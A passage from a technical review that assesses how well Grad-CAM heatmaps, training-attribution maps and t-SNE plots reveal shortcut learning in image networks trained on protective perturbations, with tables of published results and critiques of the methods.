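These tests require an image with the mark in it, but someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is may only look at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of network on images without any mark. For networks that relied on the tag, the similarity to a normal network's maps was 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem.

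That conclusion is fairly safe for Guided Backpropagation but less so for the other methods. By the team's rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But random starting values alone can change a heatmap, so the difference is a warning only if it is larger than the difference between the heatmaps of two normal networks.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a network that relied on a shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Warning participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the median with maps any further. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network.

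The median fell to 2 only in the group that had received the warning and used TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with a set of example images, so it works only if the user already suspects the right concept.

### Information that people can't read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that similarity scores are a poor way to judge heatmaps. In one test, they made artificial maps for a network with a striped shortcut. Ideal maps scored 1.000 on the measure for known shortcuts, but maps of random noise scored 0.965.

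One proposed test is to train a classifier to predict from a heatmap whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut. For each shortcut, the experiment used 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier was trained on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested on maps from the other 30 of each kind. Its accuracy is the score, so 50%, which is chance, means it found no usable information in the maps.

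The table shows the accuracies for Integrated Gradients on two collections of computer-generated shapes. The networks had to name the shape, and the researchers added the shortcut to one class.

| Shortcut | dSprites (simple flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered 3D scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 79.9% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 98.7% |

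On 3dshapes, the classifier was 98.4% accurate at recognising networks that relied on the noise, even from images that had no noise and belonged to other classes. On dSprites, its accuracy on such images was 61.0%.

Cardozo and colleagues' result is compatible with the user study. They show that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but they note that a person would see no obvious sign of it in many of the maps. The user study found that people have trouble using this information.

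The method is also less general than "unknown" suggests. The classifier was trained on maps from 70 networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect, so it may be less accurate on other shortcuts. It also outputs only whether a network relies on the shortcut, not what the shortcut is or where it lies.

### Grad-CAM heat where the network is blind

One weakness of Grad-CAM is that it gives each feature map a single weight and applies it to every cell, although later layers may use only some cells. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tested this on networks that can't use the bottom of the image.

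They first proved a result about an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a pooling layer and a linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the bottom half of the image are zero. All other weights and the filter values are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. Let $m$ be the patch of the image that a cell responds to, $h \times w$ the size of the feature maps and $h' \times w'$ their size after pooling. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM heat on the cell is at least

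$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

This is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the half that the network can't use.

Before training, Grad-CAM treats the two halves alike. Each feature map's weight is an average of random numbers, so it is negative as often as positive and doesn't depend on what the image shows. The weighted sum in a cell is therefore also negative half the time. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, which leaves a positive average that grows with the brightness of the patch. None of this depends on whether the cell is in the usable half.

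Training could change that, so the team also trained a version of VGG16, an older image network, on ImageNet. They permanently blocked the connections from the lower cells of its last feature maps, so the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the block.

They then made 200 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. Half combined two photographs and half came from an image generator. The score is the L2 norm of the heat in the strip divided by that of the whole map, and it should be zero. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the combined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. A completely even map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM concentrated heat on the visible part, but it still put a fair amount on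 pixels that had no effect.

A variant called HiResCAM scored exactly zero because it multiplies each cell by that cell's own gradient before adding up the maps, and the gradient of a blocked cell is zero. Its maps are exact for cells but not for pixels. They were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but more than half of that area can still affect the network's output, because the cells above the block also respond to pixels further down.

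Most experiments on protective perturbations use ResNet-18, where the gradient is the same in every cell of a last-layer feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps for that layer. The failure that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found can't occur there. It can occur in earlier layers, and in networks like VGG16 whose later layers treat each position differently.

### Better results for Grad-CAM

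Grad-CAM's best results come from the corner-marker demonstration described earlier, where its heatmap peaked on the marker in 100% of marked images. That demonstration is from section 39.4 of Stan Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a teaching text written with AI help, so its figures are weaker evidence than a research study's.

Grad-CAM also peaked in that corner in 92% of clean images. This isn't necessarily an error, because an empty corner is also evidence for a network that classifies images by that corner. But the 100% figure would be more convincing alongside the same measurement for a network that ignores the marker, since Clark and colleagues found that a visible mark can attract heat in any network.

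In another experiment, Grad-CAM failed to reveal a similar shortcut. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the bottom-right corner of every sheep image in a training set of sheep and cows. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. On one such image, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep.

The difference may come from which class the map explains. An empty corner supports "cow" only if the network has a feature that responds to the absence of the square, and Grad-CAM can highlight only active features. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using an image that contains the suspected mark and explaining the class linked to it. The misclassified sheep had no square, and if the map explained the predicted class, as is usual, it explained "cow" rather than the class linked to the square.

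Bacha and George's solution is to make heatmaps of training images instead, where the square is present. For a training example and a test example, they calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ and measure how closely the two gradients align:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

A high value of $S$ means that a training step on one example would also lower the loss on the other, while a strongly negative value means that the step would raise that loss. The heatmap shows how much $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their heatmaps mostly highlighted the square.

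They then varied how common the shortcut was, using CIFAR-10 images of dogs, ships and cars. They added a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in the training set, in 17 steps, and trained a new network each time. As the share rose, the networks classified more ships with the square as dogs. They still recognised dogs without the square until almost every dog image in the training set had one. Similarly, a few clean images per class preserve a network's accuracy when it is trained on partly protected data.

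For each share of marked dogs, Bacha and George took five ship images with the square and found the ten training images that most harmed each prediction. They then measured what fraction of the hottest 10% of pixels in each map was inside the square. This fraction rose with the share of marked dogs, so the heat followed the network's reliance on the shortcut.

Two other things could have contributed to the rise. When more training dogs have the square, more of the selected images will contain one, so more maps can highlight one. A coloured square also stands out, so it might attract heat even in a network that had learned to ignore it. Training a network with the square on half of every class, as in Clark and colleagues' balanced setting, would test whether it does.

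### Comparing networks over a whole dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) includes such a comparison network in its method, OSCAR. In one experiment, a network learns to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Its training set has 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who aren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who aren't blond, so sex predicts hair colour almost perfectly.

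They train two more networks on data that is roughly balanced by sex. One predicts hair colour and serves as the baseline, and the other predicts sex. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Make a Grad-CAM map for every test image with each of the three networks.
2. Divide each map into blocks and rank the blocks by their average heat.
3. Take the median rank of each block over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
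4. Remove from the rankings of the tested network and the sex network whatever the baseline's ranking can predict, and correlate what is left.

A high correlation means that the tested network's heatmaps highlight the same areas as the sex network's, beyond the overlap that recognising hair would require. For a ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.96 on the celebrity photographs. It was 0.90 to 0.92 on chest X-rays in which sex predicted fluid around the lungs, and 0.89 on brain scans in which sex predicted Alzheimer's disease.

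The correlation also fell when the shortcut became less reliable. Achara and colleagues raised the share of exceptions, such as blond men, from 0.5% of the training data to 40%. The correlation became negative for the celebrity photographs and approached zero for the chest X-rays, while accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose. This fall is better evidence than a high correlation alone, because it shows that the measure changes with how much the network relies on the shortcut.

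They also used the block scores to adjust the network, weakening features in blocks linked to sex and strengthening features in blocks linked to hair before the final averaging step. For the ResNet-50, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Applying the same adjustments in the wrong places gave 21.1% on average. On chest X-rays, where the signs of sex are more spread out, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%.

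The statistical significance of the correlations is less certain than it looks. Blocks of 16 by 16 pixels divide an image into 196 parts, but the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 49 cells. Neighbouring blocks therefore share much of their heat, while the significance test shuffles them as if they were independent. The method also requires roughly aligned images and known labels for a suspected attribute, so it can test for a suspected shortcut but won't find one that nobody has thought of.

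### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate networks that rely on the mark from networks that ignore it. When a network relies on a visible mark in one place, the map usually highlights the mark if the image contains it. In the studies that checked, maps mostly highlighted the mark even when the network ignored it. The corner-marker demonstration covers only the first case, so its 100% is compatible with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

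The watermark and the tag are both easy to see, which makes the first question easier to answer and the second harder. The blurred background, by contrast, adds no bright shape or sharp edge, and the maps missed it even though the networks depended on it.

How far a shortcut spreads across an image matters separately from how visible it is. The lightness change is obvious to anyone who compares the images, but a heatmap, which shows only location, can't represent it. OSCAR also worked less well as a guide for correcting the network when the shortcut was spread out.

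Prior knowledge of the shortcut has a large effect because it determines which image and class someone examines. Someone who suspects a tag can choose an X-ray with a tag, make a heatmap for the class linked to it and check whether the tag is highlighted. Without that suspicion, they have to notice something odd in the heatmap of an ordinary image.

Adding a comparison network reduces the false alarms, because the watermark's shape is the same for every network that processes the image and so can't explain a difference between their maps. OSCAR and the classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained both use such differences, and they gave the clearest positive results. But the networks trained without watermarked images highlighted the watermark more than the others did, so a difference still has to be interpreted.

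### Implications for protective perturbations

What follows is inference. None of these experiments used a protective perturbation, and most of them planted a mark that anyone can see.

The main risk with faint noise is probably that the heatmap will miss it. If heat tends to follow bright areas and strong edges, a change of at most 8/255 will attract very little of it, even when the noise decides every answer, and the underlying photograph will shape the map instead. A heatmap that highlights the object would then be weak evidence that the network uses the object. This could partly explain why the captioned-image model trained on error-minimising noise had a normal-looking heatmap despite its poor results, although Clark and colleagues' findings may not extend to Grad-CAM.

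The class-wise blur is the closest match to the blurred background, and gradient-based maps would probably miss it too. The one-pixel shortcut is more like the tag or the corner marker. A map with fine enough resolution should highlight that pixel, but it might also highlight the pixel for a network that ignores it.

Papers on protective perturbations usually present a different pattern, in which the heat moves away from the object. They compare two networks on the same image, so the image alone can't explain the change. But a clean photograph is unfamiliar to a network trained only on protected images, just as the watermark was to networks trained without it. A strange heatmap could result from that unfamiliarity instead of a learned shortcut.

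A better control would be a network trained on the same photographs, with the same perturbations assigned to images regardless of class. This network would be trained on the noise, but the noise would not help it predict the class. If its heatmaps looked like those of the network trained on protected images, the maps would not be evidence of a shortcut. If they consistently looked different across several training runs, the case for a shortcut would be much stronger. Because the researcher makes the perturbations, this control requires little more than another round of training.

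OSCAR would need changes before it could be used here, because it ranks the blocks of an image, and adding the same amount of heat to every block leaves the ranking unchanged. Evenly spread noise could therefore have no effect on the ranking, just as it can disappear when a program rescales a heatmap.

The noise experiment by Cardozo and colleagues is more encouraging, since a trained classifier could detect when a network relied on an image-wide shortcut. However, their noise marked only one class, and they chose its strength to make the networks rely on it as much as possible. Protective noise is limited in strength and gives each class a different pattern.

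Heatmaps of training images may suit protective perturbations best, because the training images contain the perturbation. Bacha and George's method should be able to locate a perturbation confined to a single pixel or a small patch. With noise that covers the whole image, it would have the same difficulty as any other heatmap, because there is no single region to highlight.

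## t-SNE plots of perturbations and learned features

Besides heatmaps, which each explain one image, papers on protective perturbations print scatter plots of whole datasets. Each point stands for one perturbation, or for one image as a trained network represents it. Most of these plots use t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, which is designed to keep near neighbours together in the two-dimensional plot. When the points of each class form a separate island, researchers usually conclude that the perturbations encode the class labels. Whether they are right depends on how much of the separation comes from the data and how much from t-SNE itself.

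### How t-SNE makes a plot

Take $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, for instance CIFAR-10 perturbations with 3,072 values each. For every point $i$, t-SNE turns the distances to the other points into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

Near points get almost all of the probability. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The program chooses it separately for each point, so that the entropy of the probabilities, in bits, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, a number the user sets. A point with exactly 30 equally likely neighbours has an entropy of $\log_2 30$, so a perplexity of 30 gives every point roughly 30 neighbours, or 0.6% of a CIFAR-10 class. At the lowest possible perplexity, 1, only the single nearest neighbour counts, and low values can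 break a real group into small clumps. High values account for more of the overall arrangement.

The program then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, and defines similar probabilities for the points $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in the plane:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This second curve has a heavier tail, meaning that it falls more slowly at large distances. A plane has too little room for all the moderately distant neighbours that a point can have in thousands of dimensions, and the heavy tail lets the program push them further out. With $\sigma_i = 1$, and ignoring the sums in the denominators, a distance of 1 in the original space corresponds to 0.8 in the plane, while a distance of 3 corresponds to 9.4, so the ratio between the two distances grows from 3 to almost 12.

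Finally, the program moves the points in the plane in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each pair's term in the loss has $p_{ij}$ as a factor, so separating near neighbours increases the loss a lot, whereas misplacing distant points relative to each other increases it only a little. The optimization usually ends in one of many local minima.

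### Why gaps and sizes mean little

The separate widths already remove most information about cluster size. If one isolated cluster becomes ten times wider, t-SNE makes the widths of its points ten times larger, so the probabilities stay the same and the cluster takes up about as much of the plot as before.

The gaps between clusters are unreliable because adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Each exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ gains the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels between numerator and denominator, so the probabilities stay the same.

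Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, built their main results on this cancellation. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ for a point whose average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the clusters barely differ. If all distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the score is 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10 and 10.39 and lowers the score to 0.04, but t-SNE produces exactly the same plots for both datasets at every perplexity.

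They proved that for any clustered dataset and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset with $\epsilon$ times the silhouette score and the same set of possible t-SNE plots. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each point still has the same nearest neighbours. A t-SNE plot can therefore show correctly which points are nearest to each other without showing how much nearer they are.

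A second theorem shows that, conversely, nearly identical datasets can give completely different plots. The datasets are close to a regular simplex, meaning that all their points are almost equally far apart, which is common in high dimensions. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added a single point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than they are to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. A real dataset of 2,225 news articles was more robust, and it took 220 added points to halve the silhouette score of its plot.

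Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. Strong clusters should therefore show up in a plot, but we can't infer from separate groups in a plot that the clusters are strong.

### Perturbations that cluster by class

Yu and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the perturbations alone for the first three CIFAR-10 classes, after scaling each perturbation to length one. For the noise from DeepConfuse and for error-minimising noise, each class formed its own cluster, while the clean images of the three classes mixed. The perturbations from NTGA and adversarial examples also clustered by class.

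How strong are these clusters? The cosine similarities that Zhu and colleagues measured help to answer this, because they cover pairs from different classes as well as pairs from the same class. For vectors of length one, similarity converts directly into distance:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

The last two columns below apply this formula to their averages.

| Perturbation | Cosine within a class | Cosine between classes | Typical distance within | Typical distance between |
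|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0000 | −0.0003 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 0.1232 | 0.0024 | 1.324 | 1.413 |
| Error-maximising | 0.0253 | 0.0036 | 1.396 | 1.412 |
| NTGA | 0.7757 | 0.2317 | 0.670 | 1.240 |
| Autoregressive | 0.0012 | −0.0001 | 1.413 | 1.414 |

Two error-minimising perturbations from the same class are only about 6% closer than two from different classes, so their silhouette score can't be much above 0.06, compared with up to 0.46 for NTGA. Zhu's and Yu's teams generated their noise separately, so the figures may not match exactly. But the t-SNE plots of both kinds of noise show clear clusters, as Bergam and colleagues describe.

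A 6% difference in distance is enough because distances in high dimensions vary so little. The cosine between two unrelated patterns of 3,072 independent values is typically only about 0.018 from zero. A similarity of 0.12 is much larger, so a perturbation's nearest neighbours will almost all come from its own class. t-SNE discards the large distance that all pairs have in common and keeps the small difference. This helps show whether the noise carries the label, but the width of the gaps in the plot doesn't measure the strength of the shortcut.

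### Clusters and linear separability

A linear classifier may fail even when a t-SNE plot shows points clustered by class. For example, the data could form four tight clumps at the corners of a square, with one class at two opposite corners and the other class at the remaining two. A t-SNE plot would show four separate clusters, each a single colour, but no straight line separates the two classes.

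Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that linearly separable data may also look inseparable in a t-SNE plot. Their example is a perturbation called entangled features, whose separability other researchers had judged only from such plots. To see how this can happen, suppose each point has 3,072 values of +1 or −1, where the first value gives the class and the rest are random. A linear classifier that uses only the first value is always right. But a difference in class adds only 4 to a squared distance of about 6,140, while the random values make that distance vary by about 111 from pair to pair. Each point's nearest neighbours are therefore a random mix of both classes, and the t-SNE plot shows the classes mixed together.

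The one-pixel shortcut should behave the same way in a plot of the protected images rather than the perturbations, because one altered pixel determines the label but hardly changes the distance between two photographs.

Any plot of perturbations should therefore be shown with a linear fit. Average cosine similarity measures how much the perturbations in a class have in common, but it can miss a shared rule, as it does for autoregressive noise. Zhu and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class of perturbations, which accounts for how pixel values vary together, and computed a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fits. For autoregressive noise, this revealed a difference between classes that barely affects the average cosine. The divergence was 0.0353 between classes and 0.0002 between two halves of the same class, compared with 0.0002 and 0.0001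 for random noise.

None of these averages predicts exactly how a t-SNE plot will look, because the plot depends on each point's nearest neighbours, not on typical pairs. The most direct check on the plot would be the share of each point's nearest neighbours in the original space that have its label.

### Noise made for training without labels

Some noise protects images without clustering by class. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared noise designed for ordinary training with noise designed for contrastive learning in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*. Contrastive learning uses no labels. It makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to represent them similarly. Training a linear layer on the frozen network's output then produces a classifier.

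Ren and colleagues found that noise for one kind of training usually fails against the other. They therefore built a perturbation that works against both, by minimising the contrastive loss plus a term that makes the noise cluster by class:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \text{average over pairs of classes } i,j \text{ of } \frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s perturbations from their centre (not their width in the t-SNE plot), and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, with SimCLR as the contrastive method.

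| Noise in the training images | Ordinary training | Contrastive training | Classes in the t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% | |
| Error-minimising | 14.74% | 89.79% | Clustered, with some mixing |
| Synthetic patches | 19.23% | 88.93% | Separate |
| Contrastive only | 92.86% | 47.78% | Mixed |
| Contrastive with the clustering term | 10.67% | 52.38% | Separate |

The contrast between the last two rows fits the shortcut account well. Noise that clusters by class ruins ordinary training, while noise that mixes by class does almost nothing to it. But the purely contrastive noise still cuts accuracy by nearly half after contrastive training. That training uses no labels and needs a feature that two versions of one image share. There is no reason for such a shortcut to follow the classes, so a plot coloured by class can't rule it out.

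The clusters in the last row only confirm that the extra term did its job. The accuracies are what connect it to the damage.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE doesn't describe the high-dimensional space accurately, but still interpret fine details of their plots. In their plot of error-minimising noise, some points lie among those of another class, which they argue makes those points confusing for classification. But a linear classifier can fit this type of noise perfectly, so their interpretation is probably an example of the mistake that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn about.

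The ratio in the clustering term can mislead in the same way. Zhu and colleagues' cosines imply a ratio of about 3.8 for error-minimising noise, so the combined spread of two classes is nearly four times the distance between their centres. Such classes would overlap heavily in two dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions most of the spread lies in directions that don't matter for telling the classes apart.

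The plots also don't reliably show which type of noise protects better. Synthetic patches look more cleanly separated than error-minimising noise, but in the table they protect slightly less well. In another set of runs the patches protected better, with 14.07% against 15.88% for error-minimising noise (lower is better).

An experiment in the same paper shows a more basic limit of t-SNE plots. Before training, Ren and colleagues gave each image the error-minimising perturbation of another image from the same class. Accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.59% to 21.63% on CIFAR-100, but stayed about the same with synthetic patches. Part of the protection from error-minimising perturbations therefore comes from how each one fits its own image. A t-SNE plot of the perturbations alone cannot show this, because the swap leaves the set of perturbations and their labels unchanged.

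Ren and colleagues also extended their CIFAR-10 noise to other datasets by blending pairs of perturbations. In the plot for SVHN, the house-number dataset, some clusters are much larger than others because SVHN has more images of some digits. The CIFAR-10 noise still protected the data, holding accuracy on a balanced part of SVHN to about 10%, compared with 27.59% for error-minimising noise transferred the same way.

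### Plots of a trained model's features

The plots so far show the noise added to the training data. Others show a trained network's internal representations of images. These bear more directly on what the network learned, but they require controlling for more factors.

*Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* includes two t-SNE plots for CLIP. The section on heatmaps describes the paper's image noise and caption triggers. For the plots, Liu, Jia and colleagues used groups of five altered copies of one image, each copy with a different caption. The first plot shows how a model trained on clean data represents clean samples. The copies of an image are close together, as are their captions, and each image is near its own caption. The second plot shows how a model trained on protected data represents protected samples. Each image is still near its own caption, but the copies of the same image are no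 longer close together. They conclude that the model learned the link between noise and trigger.

That explanation is plausible. If the representation followed the content, five copies of one photograph should stay together whatever noise they carry. However, the second plot differs from the first in both the model and the samples, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the change. Two more plots would separate the causes:

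- If clean samples also drift apart in the model trained on protected data, that model has become worse at representing content. If they stay together, the model can still group images by content, and the noise and triggers in the samples cause the drift.
- If protected samples drift apart in the model trained on clean data, then the noise and triggers can move the representations without any shortcut learning. This could well happen, since small optimised changes often move a network's representations a long way.

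The closeness of images and their captions mostly shows that training on the protected data succeeded, because CLIP's training loss rewards it. The poor ranking of captions for clean test images is stronger evidence that the model lost something. The average cosine similarity between copies, and between images and their captions, for all four combinations would be more informative than the plots, because t-SNE can enlarge a slight drift into a wide gap.

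Accuracy is a better guide than overlapping classes in a feature plot to whether a representation has collapsed, meaning that the network no longer distinguishes the classes. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with no access to earlier images. They poisoned only the third pair, applying a visible corruption, such as blur, to one of its two classes. With one common training method, final accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier classes and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. This damage is serious, but the scores are still far above chance for a choice among ten classes, which suggests that the representation did not collapse completely. The comparison with protective perturbations is rough, because the corruption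 is much stronger.

### Images that no longer match their prompts

Plots of representations have also supported the view that image generators learn shortcuts. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, guided by a text prompt. DreamBooth personalises such a model by fine-tuning it on around four photographs of a person with a prompt like "a photo of sks person", where the rare string "sks" identifies the person. Afterwards, prompts containing "sks" should produce new pictures of that person.

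During fine-tuning, the program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an encoded photograph and trains the model to predict that noise from the noisy version $z_t$, the step $t$ and the prompt $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

A second term of the same form uses ordinary pictures of people, so that the model retains the general meaning of "person". Several methods for protecting photographs alternate between fine-tuning a substitute model on the perturbed photographs and adjusting the perturbation to raise this loss. The main method in the experiments below changes each pixel value by at most 11/255.

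Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, explain the damage as a mismatch between image and prompt. In CLIP's shared space for images and texts, a portrait normally lies near phrases about people. The perturbation moves it away from them, so fine-tuning has to connect the prompt to an image that no longer resembles a person in this space. The second loss term preserves the existing meaning of "person", so the identifier, which has almost no meaning of its own, becomes associated mainly with the perturbation's pattern. Later prompts for "sks person" then produce distorted, noisy images.

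Random noise as strong as the protective perturbations didn't harm fine-tuning, so changing pixel values alone isn't enough to cause the harm. The generated portraits were also more distorted than the slightly perturbed photographs, which suggests that the model learned noisiness in general instead of copying the specific pattern.

To show the mismatch, they ran clean portraits, perturbed portraits and prompts about a person's face through CLIP, and plotted the results with t-SNE, UMAP and truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). In all three plots, the perturbed portraits had moved away from the region for "person". Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP also produces nearly the same clusters for real data and for an impostor. Truncated SVD is more useful here because it projects the points onto a few directions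 with a linear formula and doesn't rescale each neighbourhood, so it can't create a gap the way t-SNE does.

They also used CLIP as a classifier, comparing each image with texts for "person" and "noise". It was more likely to classify the perturbed portraits as "noise". This is the best check on the mismatch because it tests the claim about meaning directly, without relying on distances in a two-dimensional plot. Comparing each portrait's similarity to its prompt before and after perturbation would measure the size of the shift.

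Movement in CLIP's space could be a side effect of the perturbation rather than the cause of the damage. The random-noise control can't rule this out, because optimised noise differs from random noise in many ways. The paper's seven protections would allow a better test because they did different amounts of damage. They lowered a facial resemblance score, which runs from −1 to 1, from −0.13 after clean fine-tuning to between −0.18 and −0.67. If the mismatch causes the damage, the protections that move portraits furthest from their prompts should lower the score most.

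Liu, Chen and colleagues come closer to a causal test by changing the training prompts. They add "with t@j noisy pattern" to the prompts for the perturbed photographs and "without t@j noisy pattern" to those for ordinary people. The model can then connect the noise to the added phrase and the identifier to the person. When generating images, they use the "without" phrase and steer the model away from words such as "noisy" and "low quality". With no other defence, the resemblance score rose from −0.271 to 0.160 and the image-quality score from −0.425 to 0.038. Images generated from the identifier by a model trained without this defence also resembled what a model trained with it had learned for the noise phrase.

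This supports the link between identifier and noise better than any of the plots, though some of the gain may not come from breaking that link. Steering away from "low quality" could improve any model's pictures. The full method, which also cleans the photographs first, raised the quality score from 0.15 to 0.54 even for unperturbed photographs.

The exact noise phrase also made a surprising difference. The average of the two scores was 0.344 with "t@j noisy pattern" and −0.610 with "bhi noisy perturbation". If the noise became linked to any spare phrase, two phrases this similar should have worked about equally well. The tests used only four people with eight photographs each, so some of the difference may be chance.

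## Useful features that survive training on protected images

The inner layers of a network trained on protected images may hold useful features that don't affect its output. The swap test therefore can't confirm the widespread belief among researchers that such networks learn only the shortcut. A plot of the network's features can't confirm it either, because it shows how the features lie relative to each other but not what a different classifier could do with them.

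### Training a new last layer

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for such features with deep feature reweighting, a technique for networks that have learned spurious correlations. A ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 numbers, its features, and a final linear layer converts these into class scores. Deep feature reweighting replaces only the final layer:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images for 60 passes through the data and save a copy after each pass.
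2. Run 5,000 clean training images through a saved copy and record the 512 features of each.
3. Fit a new linear layer that predicts the true labels from these features.
4. Measure accuracy on clean test images.

The earlier layers never change, so the new layer's accuracy depends on features that were already there. Even random features are of some use, since the new layer reached 35.97% accuracy on an untrained network with random parameters. This is the right baseline, rather than the 10% expected from guessing.

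| Training images | Best accuracy with a new last layer | Compared with random features |
|---|---|---|
| None (random network) | 35.97% | |
| Adversarial examples | 69.99% | +34.02 |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| Autoregressive perturbation | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| One pixel | 47.70% | +11.73 |
| Synthetic patches | 43.31% | +7.34 |
| Noise made to survive adversarial training | 41.02% | +5.05 |
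| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% | +3.59 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% | −1.88 |

The belief is clearly wrong for adversarial examples, autoregressive noise and NTGA, but close to the truth for error-minimising noise. Each figure is the best of 60 saved copies, while the random network was tested only once, so a gain of three to five points is weak evidence of useful features. Even with this advantage, none of the 60 copies in the last row beat random features, so training on class-wise error-minimising noise left the network with less usable information about the content than it had at the start.

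Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also take it as evidence of useful features that all the trained networks, including the one in the last row, had a lower test loss than the random network. This evidence is weaker, because the random network's loss was 2.379, while a classifier that gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of only 2.302. A classifier with 36% accuracy can have a higher loss than that only if it is very confident in its mistakes, so the comparison may mostly reflect overconfidence.

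Deep feature reweighting is more useful as a measurement than as a way around the protection, because someone with 5,000 clean images could train a network directly on them. Yu's team reached 82.6% that way, well above any result in the table.

The results also depend on the architecture. With autoregressive noise, VGG-16 beat its random-feature baseline by 1.29 points, while GoogLeNet fell 7.96 points below its own. A vision transformer gained 23.13 points, but the paper gives the same numbers for NTGA, so one of the two may be a copying error. The transformer beat its random baseline by at least 7 points on every kind of noise. Adversarial examples left useful features in every architecture, probably because they contain real features of the classes.

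### Accuracy during training

An earlier checkpoint of a network sometimes has more useful features than the final one. But with adversarial examples and NTGA, the features kept improving throughout training, even while the network's own accuracy on clean images stayed low. The final network trained on adversarial examples reached nearly 70% accuracy with a new last layer.

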